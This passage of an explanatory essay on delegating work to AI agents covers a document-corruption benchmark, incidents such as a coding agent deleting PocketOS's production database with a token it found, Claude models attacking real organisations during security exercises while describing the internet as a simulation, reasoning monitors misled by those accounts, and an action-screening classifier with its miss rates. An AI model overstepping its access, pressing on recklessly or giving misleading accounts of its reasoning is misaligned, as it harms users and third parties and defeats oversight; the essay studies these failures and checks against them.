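where s is the original document, ŝ is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim measures how similar their contents are, from 0 to 1. Each field has its own way of measuring similarity. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers the score.

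Nineteen models each went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, with every document. The three best finished with these scores, as percentages:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Their average final score was 75%, so they lost about a quarter of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields.

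### Why the average loss is misleading

If the three models had lost the same share of the content at every step, each step would have kept

0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

of what was there before, a loss of about 1.4%. For a ledger with 200 entries, that would mean about three damaged entries after the first edit. A person might decide to live with that and correct the mistakes as they turned up.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from critical failures, which they defined as a drop of at least 10 points in a document's score in one round trip. In many other round trips, the document came back almost perfect.

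Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38.1% of its runs, and these failures accounted for 86.3% of its total loss. Its average loss was 19.1 points, which allows a rough calculation:

- Critical failures cost 0.863 × 19.1 ≈ 16.5 points, averaged over all runs.
- All of that fell on 38.1% of the runs, so those lost about 16.5 ÷ 0.381 ≈ 43 points each.
- Smaller errors cost the remaining 2.6 points.

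After 20 edits, most people in this position would therefore get back a nearly intact document, and the rest would get one with close to half its content missing or wrong. Hardly anyone would see a steady loss of 1.4%.

This makes it easy to trust a model too soon. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so someone who checked the first result carefully would usually find nothing seriously wrong. Models with similar early scores can also finish far apart. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

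Missing text is easier to notice the more of it there is, and it caused most of the damage by weaker models. The stronger models mostly corrupted content that was still there, which can be hard to notice even when the error is large. For example, a ledger with the right number of entries but the wrong amounts can look fine at a glance.

### Why Python was different

Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved it without loss, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same researchers, reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python. Models also did better on other highly structured material, such as database definitions, than on recipes or fiction. Laban and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a computer can check the answers during training.

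If that is right, success in software is a poor guide to performance in other professions. The researchers warn users not to assume that a model good in one field will be good in another.

DELEGATE-52 gives an explicit instruction for each edit and scores the model on whether the content survives, so its Python result doesn't show that agents write good Python. FrontierCode leaves part of the job for the agent to infer, and the best models score around 50% on it. An agent can be very reliable at making a specified change to code but much less reliable at working out which change a maintainer would want.

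### How far the document results carry over

After the paper attracted attention, its researchers published follow-up notes clarifying its claims. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long jobs with little human checking between steps. It doesn't measure models' overall ability or user satisfaction. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and say real products can reduce it with repeated checks and specialised tools.

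Those are fair points, and the test is harsh in other ways. People seldom ask for a document to be split up and put back together ten times, and such edits were harder for the models than local changes. A company would also normally keep the original, so it could recover from a bad edit if somebody noticed it.

Adding tools didn't solve the problem. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run code. Their final scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often rewrote files by hand instead of using code to change only the relevant part. As the researchers acknowledge, a better harness might well improve the scores.

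Real work can also be harder than the test, which used short documents. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. It also did worse when the prompt included related documents it didn't need, which is common in an office. Over 100 interactions, its score fell below 60.

All of these models are now out of date, and scores rose quickly between releases. GPT-4o, from November 2024, finished with 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, finished with 71.5. Current models probably lose less. But the better models in the test still made severe errors. These came later and less often, so a person may have stopped checking by the time one occurs.

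## What goes wrong at levels nobody watches?

Someone can at least inspect a corrupted ledger, but when an agent's mistake is in an action, the result the person asked for can still be perfectly good. In the documented cases, the harm came from an action the agent took on the way to an acceptable result, or from a premise that nobody checked. Harm could also come from text that hardly anyone reads, though there is much less evidence of that.

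### Good results from harmful actions

After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier in auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Anthropic describes two other actions the classifier stopped. In one, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the other, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

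Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds examples adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. The table lists some of these alongside the first two cases above.

| Request | How the agent seems to have read it | What it tried to do | What someone checking the result would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a report to an internal drive | Put the report somewhere people can open it | Publish it on a public site | A working link to the right report |
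| Set up read-only access to billing | Find a role that includes billing | Grant full control of the account | A user who can read the bills |
| "Clean up old branches" | Include branches on the shared server | Delete the remote branches that matched a pattern | A tidy list of branches |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the job with the most similar name | Delete a job that might belong to someone else | A message reporting a cancelled job |
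| Deploy some software | Get the deployment through | Retry with the safety check switched off | A successful deployment |

The second and last columns are inferences from short descriptions. Anthropic doesn't report what the user asked for before the mass shutdown, so it is hard to judge how far Claude strayed from the request.

Someone checking these results could easily find nothing wrong. The excess access to the cloud account might do no harm for months, until somebody misused it.

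Anthropic chose these examples to promote the classifier, so they don't show how often it fails. The company's log also includes earlier incidents in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a production database. The attempted migrations carry the same danger as the Trash folder example, where the code is fine but the terminal is connected to real users' bookmarks.

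### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes what happened on 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

1. The agent ran into a mismatch in the login credentials.
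2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to do this. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single command. The volume contained the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately.

Crane had asked for work on staging, and he describes no point at which anyone had to approve the deletion. A permission prompt might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of characters, with nothing to show that it held live data.

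In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds. A program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers got no such delay. Railway had put the protection on the website, where it expected people to act, but the agent sent its request directly to the servers. The company has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

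The two accounts disagree about whether Railway let users limit what a token could do. Crane says it didn't, and that he created the token to manage web addresses. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. In both accounts, the token PocketOS had in a file could do far more than its owner realised.

Crane also discovered that Railway's backups had apparently been lost with the volume. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. For more than 30 hours, Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane was rebuilding those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

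Chandler (2026) writes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent ignored instructions prohibiting destructive commands. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards covered only destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, so deleting the volume violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

Something similar happened outside software in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox.

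*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) lists more cases. One agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Another responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. Madden, writing for a company that makes database tools, argues that these are failures of tools rather than agents. The PocketOS case partly supports this, since a 48-hour delay would have made the incident much less serious. But a better tool wouldn't change the fact that the agent went looking for a token nobody had given it.

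### When every step follows from a false premise

The PocketOS agent made one bad decision and acted on it almost immediately. An agent can also work for hours from a false premise that makes each new step look reasonable. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find hidden information on a fictional company's computer.

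People wrote prompts telling the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left access open. Nobody checked the false premise during the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One run contained almost 1,900 actions.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that examine new packages. The model then used access it had gained from one of these systems to enter the company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation.

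Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise anyway, because the name matched the fictional target's and the system was within reach. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It broke into unrelated organisations' systems before it recognised a real company's name and stopped. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

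To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was dealing with real systems, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, with 66% judged real in isolation and 31% during the run.

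This is a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, and the company later withdrew its reading of them as closer to operational failures, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

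### Misreading, recklessness or a different aim?

One way to separate these explanations is to change the evidence the agent has and see whether its actions change. An agent that misread its situation should stop when it gets the missing fact. A reckless agent carries on with its task even though it might cause harm. An agent with a different aim would do things the task didn't call for, and might try to hide them.

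Anthropic ran this kind of test by restarting the models partway through the original runs with edited evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. This suggests that the model had misread the situation, though carelessly, because it had almost never questioned its assumption.

Mythos 5 looks worse. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and stronger evidence raised that to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only telling it outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

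Anthropic calls this recklessness, combined with reasoning biased towards continuing. The evidence doesn't settle whether the model sincerely held its stated belief. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested more doubt than it expressed.

The internal research model stopped in the original run, but partly by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another test, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. Part of the recklessness may therefore come from giving an agent a task it can't complete and no acceptable way to abandon it.

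Anthropic found no sign that the models had a different aim. Every model kept trying to solve its exercise, and none tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The PocketOS deletion seems to combine recklessness with a misreading. Anthropic's post on auto mode distinguishes "overeager" agents, which go beyond what the user would approve, from agents that make an honest mistake about what an action affects. In the post's examples, an overeager agent uses a credential it happened to find, and a mistaken agent takes a shared resource for a test one. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found. It may also have misjudged what the deletion would affect, since it later wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. But it wrote this after Crane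 demanded an explanation, and a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. There is much stronger evidence that it searched for the token.

Anthropic also attributes the three older incidents in its log to overeagerness. It separately lists hijacking by instructions an attacker planted in a file or web page, but none of the cases here seems to involve an attacker.

Newer models behave better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. But the behaviour doesn't require a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which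 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. The PocketOS case happened in ordinary use, and its agent also got past an obstacle by using access that nobody had meant it to have.

### Briefs, summaries and notes that few people open

Sometimes the crucial information is somewhere the person could read it but probably won't. In the Bun rewrite, an agent left a comment that a number was temporary, and nobody acted on it. At PocketOS, the token was in a file unrelated to the work.

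Agents also write text for one another and for themselves, but there is little evidence that this has caused accidents. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved one model working alone, and none of the accounts of deleted data lists a message between agents as the cause. This isn't very reassuring, because someone would have to read the messages to discover that one of them was the cause.

Such an accident can happen in Claude Code because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches" and the main agent tells a subagent to delete twelve named branches from the shared server. Within the subagent's session, the user appears to have asked for exactly that. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original words are still available for comparison.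 A user who reads only their own request and the final report would see no sign that the request had changed.

Summaries can have equally hard-to-see effects. In the email experiment described earlier, agents often deleted messages after a summary dropped the user's instruction to wait. The Mythos 5 run suggests that a summary can also affect how a model describes its situation. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The figure later fell to between 5% and 25%, dropped almost to zero after the harness first summarised the context, and jumped to about 40% after the second summary. This was one run, and Anthropic notes the jumps without explaining them.

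An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%.

The best hint about stored memory comes from the internal research model, which kept notes for itself. When Anthropic challenged the model's conclusion that the internet was a replica, the model proposed in one answer to rewrite part of those notes to record only verified facts. So the false conclusion was probably already in the notes, where the model could later have treated it as established. Nothing shows that this happened, but if it had, someone who read only the latest actions wouldn't have known where the idea came from.

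### Do on-call engineers lose touch with the system?

When a live system fails, on-call engineers usually start by looking up who wrote the broken code and getting that person to help, as Sylvain Kalache describes in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026). The records still provide a name, but if that person prompted an agent to write the code, they may not know how it works either.

Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers who have recently troubleshot a service will notice when something about it looks odd, and that those who rarely troubleshoot lose this awareness first and their debugging skills later. InfoQ (2026) extends Bainbridge's point about lost practice to on-call work and calls it the Leftover Principle. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, predicts that AI code review will be better on average but worse in the rare cases that wake engineers at night.

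These are arguments and predictions rather than measurements. The experiment with planted errors supports the first step of the argument, but only for short pieces of newly written code. A proper test would compare how long teams take to recover from serious failures before and after they hand maintenance to agents. Recovery could become slower or faster, since an agent can search logs much faster than a tired engineer. Engineers have also always had to repair unfamiliar code after its authors left the company.

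A talk published by InfoQ makes the familiar comparison with compilers, but the speaker thinks teams must keep training junior engineers to monitor the work that gets automated. That seems right for agents, because the team that delegates writing the code usually has to fix it too.

The PocketOS case shows that people can be unaware of how a system works before an agent does anything. Crane didn't know what his token could do or what would happen to his backups. He might have had both gaps in his knowledge for years without noticing.

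### Don't people cause these accidents too?

People sometimes wrongly blame AI agents for failures at levels nobody watches. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was responsible and no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the same explanation.

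Comparing how accident-prone agents and people are requires counting accidents per task for both, on similar work with similar access. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but this isn't a rate without the number of tasks agents completed. Such counts miss accidents that companies keep quiet about and can include stories that turn out to be wrong, like the Swedish one.

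The rate of security incidents Anthropic found depended heavily on which tasks it searched. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Neither figure estimates the risk of giving an agent access to a company's database, and there is no comparable figure for people. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode doesn't provide one, because an agent did the work in both.

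The available figures therefore don't show that agents cause more accidents than people would. Abdelwahab argues that their accidents are different because a person usually knows that "production" means the live system, and stops and asks for help after a mistake, while an agent may keep going and make things worse. This fits the long security runs, but Abdelwahab offers no data, and many people also try to fix their mistakes before anyone notices.

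The damage from an accident also depends on what survives it. PocketOS got its data back. TV4 still had the raw footage but lost the finished edit, so the show had to be edited again and won't air until 2027.

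## What can replace reading the lower levels?

If people don't read an agent's code and commands, something else has to check them. Proofs, tests, automatic screening of actions and review by other AI models can each do part of this checking, but each depends on something a person still has to read, such as a theorem or the expected answer in a test.

### Reading the theorem and leaving the proof to a program

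Delegation across levels works best in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges that is always enough to walk from any corner to any other. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes Δ(d, n) for the largest diameter of any polytope with d dimensions and n sides. According to the conjecture, some polynomial f limits it:

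Δ(d, n) ≤ f(d, n)

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that the number of edges needed to travel between any two vertices of a polytope is bounded by a polynomial in its dimension and number of facets. An AI from OpenAI disproved it in a 57-page paper (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Huiberts has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

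Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms, regardless of the proof's length or who wrote it. A person needs to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms, in case someone has added the result as an axiom. For the Hirsch disproof, a reader would check that the Lean definitions of words like "polytope" and "diameter" match what mathematicians mean by them.

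The kernel can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. Lean's developers have fixed it. Lean (2026), an overview of the language, lists several independently written kernels, so people can check an important proof with more than one.

Checking a proof also doesn't establish how much the result matters. The simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so the disproof rules out a fast version that only does this. But Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited, because real implementations use tricks that the theorem doesn't cover.

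### How often the formal statement is wrong

The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes many ways this can happen. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right but mean something else. One statement in the paper kept an inequality but dropped the second half of the problem, which asked when the two sides are equal.

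Some mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean are exposed when the proof fails. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. If the Lean version leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, the statement is false and can't be proved. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

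*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, all reviewed by people with relevant expertise. An audit of 100 found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The project also runs automatic provers on its statements, and their results mostly expose faulty ones.

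When AI models do the translating, the error rate depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 227 university-level statements. An agent running GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted faithful translations for only 57.7% of them. The judges rejected 67 translations that were valid Lean, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of these were wrong, which is 23.8% of all the statements.

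A similar review of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 counted only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as errors, or about 1% of the 454 they attempted. That figure is probably too low, because the reviewers were AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and the count leaves out any errors in translations that the judge accepted.

Translations are less likely to be faithful when the original contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system quietly fixed a student's mistake because the statement wouldn't compile otherwise, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Someone who asks for a proof of a mistaken claim could therefore get a valid proof of a different claim.

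Evidence from research problems is more reassuring. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a person reviewed all 44 conjectures that one AI system had resolved and found no mistranslations. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 expert assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. No confirmed substantive error remained, though some of the assessments checked only part of a proof.

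Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the theorem in Lean from the theorem in the paper and from the achievement that a company advertises. The distinction matters for OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the check of one doesn't show that Lean has checked this statement too.

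### Proofs about software

People can delegate programs in the same way. The Lean overview describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that it never damages data. In simplified form, and for data up to a size limit, the theorem is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

A person can rely on that line without reading the code. But a program that returned the data unchanged, without compressing it, would also satisfy the theorem. Someone has to notice this and either add a requirement or test the size of the output.

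The guarantee also applies only to the code the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib on many automatically generated inputs. A post of the same name on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The testing found two bugs outside the proofs, including one in the supporting software that runs Lean programs.

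Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measured how often a specification allows more than one output for the same input. They call such specifications weak, and Djinnlang rejects this kind of ambiguity. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers state what must be true of a result and a verifier checks the code against it.

One of their example programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, it correctly returns 462. But the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

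Of the 3,910 verified methods in two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications, meaning ones that allow more than one output for the same input. This can be acceptable, since a user may not care which of two equally short routes a program returns. A specification that allows only one output can still require the wrong one. But people seem to overestimate how much specifications restrict a program's output. In the benchmark that people had labelled by hand, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification as strong.

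These are short benchmark programs, but Silva and colleagues also cite a case from IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its code carried out each request exactly once, though its specification didn't require this. Researchers removed this protection with a small patch, and the faulty code still passed verification. Anyone relying on a proof about software therefore needs to read the specification and look for faults it would allow.

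### Tests need someone who knows the right answer

A wrong answer, such as 0 for the number of rungs, is easier to spot than a missing part of a formula. A test makes use of this by comparing the program's answer in one particular case with the expected answer.

Tests can expose bad specifications as well as bad code. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced specifications and proof hints that verified 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. The tests supplied with the programs exposed every faulty specification, including some where the code had passed verification. This works because Dafny uses only a method's specification to reason about calls to that method. For example, if the specification says only that the number of rungs isn't negative, Dafny can't prove that the answer is 462, so a test that expects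 462 fails. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a similar finding, that running specifications catches errors AI judges miss.

All of this assumes somebody knows the answer is 462. Software researchers call the difficulty of knowing the correct answer the oracle problem. An older program can supply the answers, as one did for Bun, and some tests avoid the problem by checking that one operation undoes another, such as decompressing a compressed file. Neither approach would reveal how long to keep a deleted bookmark. If an agent picks seven days and writes a test that expects deletion after seven days, the test passes and the choice looks deliberate. A person who doesn't read the code should at least read the expected answers in the tests.

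Tests also miss cases that nobody thought of. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FastAPI, a framework for building web services. Developers can nest one group of web addresses inside another. An agent had to add a setting that could be on, off or unset, where an unset inner group should follow the outer one. After one of its tests failed, the agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests passed. But with an extra level of nesting, the code turned "unset" into "off", so switching the setting on at the outer level had no effect. Three levels with three possible values each already give 27 combinations.

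A type checker can examine code that no test runs, as it did with the unfinished Trash feature in the Waypoint study. But it would confirm only that the cleanup period is a number, so it would accept either seven or 30.

### Screening actions before they run

Proofs and tests check what the agent made, but they would usually miss a database that it deleted along the way. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is meant to stop such actions before they run. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows:

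1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new subagents.
3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before making the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the decision returns to the person. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the session ends.

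The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. This might have helped with Mythos 5, whose reasoning would have misled monitors that read it. The classifier also doesn't receive what the tools return, which protects it from instructions hidden in a web page but leaves it with less information. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

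More than twenty default rules determine what the classifier blocks. They cover destroying data, sending it to external destinations, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, skipping reviews, and interfering with other people's work. Users can edit the rules. In auto mode, asking the agent to send data externally isn't enough to get it sent, so users must switch modes or run the command themselves.

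The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

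The comparison of flagged sessions described earlier, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, depends on how Anthropic selected the sessions. The sessions came from May and June 2026, and only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

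The percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so the overall risk also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions (these numbers are invented). Serious harm would then appear in

- 100 × 0.063 = 6.3 manual sessions
- 300 × 0.024 = 7.2 auto mode sessions

and auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates, so the comparison supports auto mode only if they were similar.

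Even a perfect version of this classifier would leave the plan and the code for someone else to check.

### AI code review, with and without the action log

Another AI model can read the code instead. Luo and colleagues cite two studies of how well this works. In one, developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, though some of the rejected comments may have been correct but unwanted. In the other, which covered 1.02 million pull requests, agent involvement was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

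Reviewers normally see only the diff and the rest of the codebase. Luo and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more problems when they can also see how the agent worked. Three combinations of model and harness each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations. The researchers had a model compare each implementation with a reference solution and list its problems, 882 in total. On 100 human-written pull requests, this method recovered 81% of human reviewers' comments.

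GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the implementations in two harnesses, without seeing the reference solutions. It received a log containing the user's request, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their output.

| What the reviewer had besides the code | Known problems found | Problems found that explain a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| The full log | 25.87% | – |
| The log, consulted after an independent look at the code | 27.08% | 32.49% |
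| The log, with the reviewer picking out useful evidence first | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| The log, turned into questions linked to evidence | 30.35% | 40.40% |

Giving reviewers the full log helped in four of the six combinations of coding agent and review harness, though they opened only about 10% of its text. In the best method, reviewers first listed specific doubts, each with its source in the log and a way to check it. A reviewer found the FastAPI bug this way, because the log showed that the agent had already had trouble with which setting takes priority.

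In another case, an agent wrote that a new way of converting data would still apply developers' custom rules. The reviewer tested this and found that it didn't. The agent's message gave the reviewer something specific to test, though it didn't prove that anything was wrong.

Part of the improvement may come from seeing the user's request rather than the log. Reviewers who saw only the code weren't told what the task was, while all the others could read the request. This might explain why messages alone did so well, but it can't explain why the list of questions beat the full log, because both included the request.

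Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. Reviewers who used the list of questions made about as many comments as those who saw only the code (1,994 and 1,945), so commenting more doesn't explain why they found more problems. Reviews with the list typically cost $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for reviews with only the code. The last column of the table is based on only 51 problems.

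Even the best method missed about 70% of the known problems. Some of the missed problems may be reasonable design choices that differ from the reference solution, especially since *TestJack* classed 29 of these 113 tasks as underspecified. Still, a short list of comments from an AI reviewer doesn't show that little is wrong.

### Why a second check may add little

GPT-5.6 Sol was worst at reviewing its own code. From the code alone, it found 16% to 17% of the known problems in its own code, compared with 24% to 28% in code by the other two models. Having the full log made it slightly worse at reviewing its own code. Its code had only about half as many known problems as theirs, so those may have been harder to find. It may also have missed the same things as a reviewer that it had missed as a programmer.

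The chance that a mistake gets past two checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes and each of two checks catches 80% of them on its own. The first check misses 200.

- If the checks fail independently, the second misses 20% of those 200, and 40 mistakes remain.
- If they tend to fail on the same cases, the second might miss 90% of those 200, and 180 remain.

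In the second case, a check that catches 800 mistakes on its own adds only 20 to those the first check caught. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier caught 937 and human review added 6.

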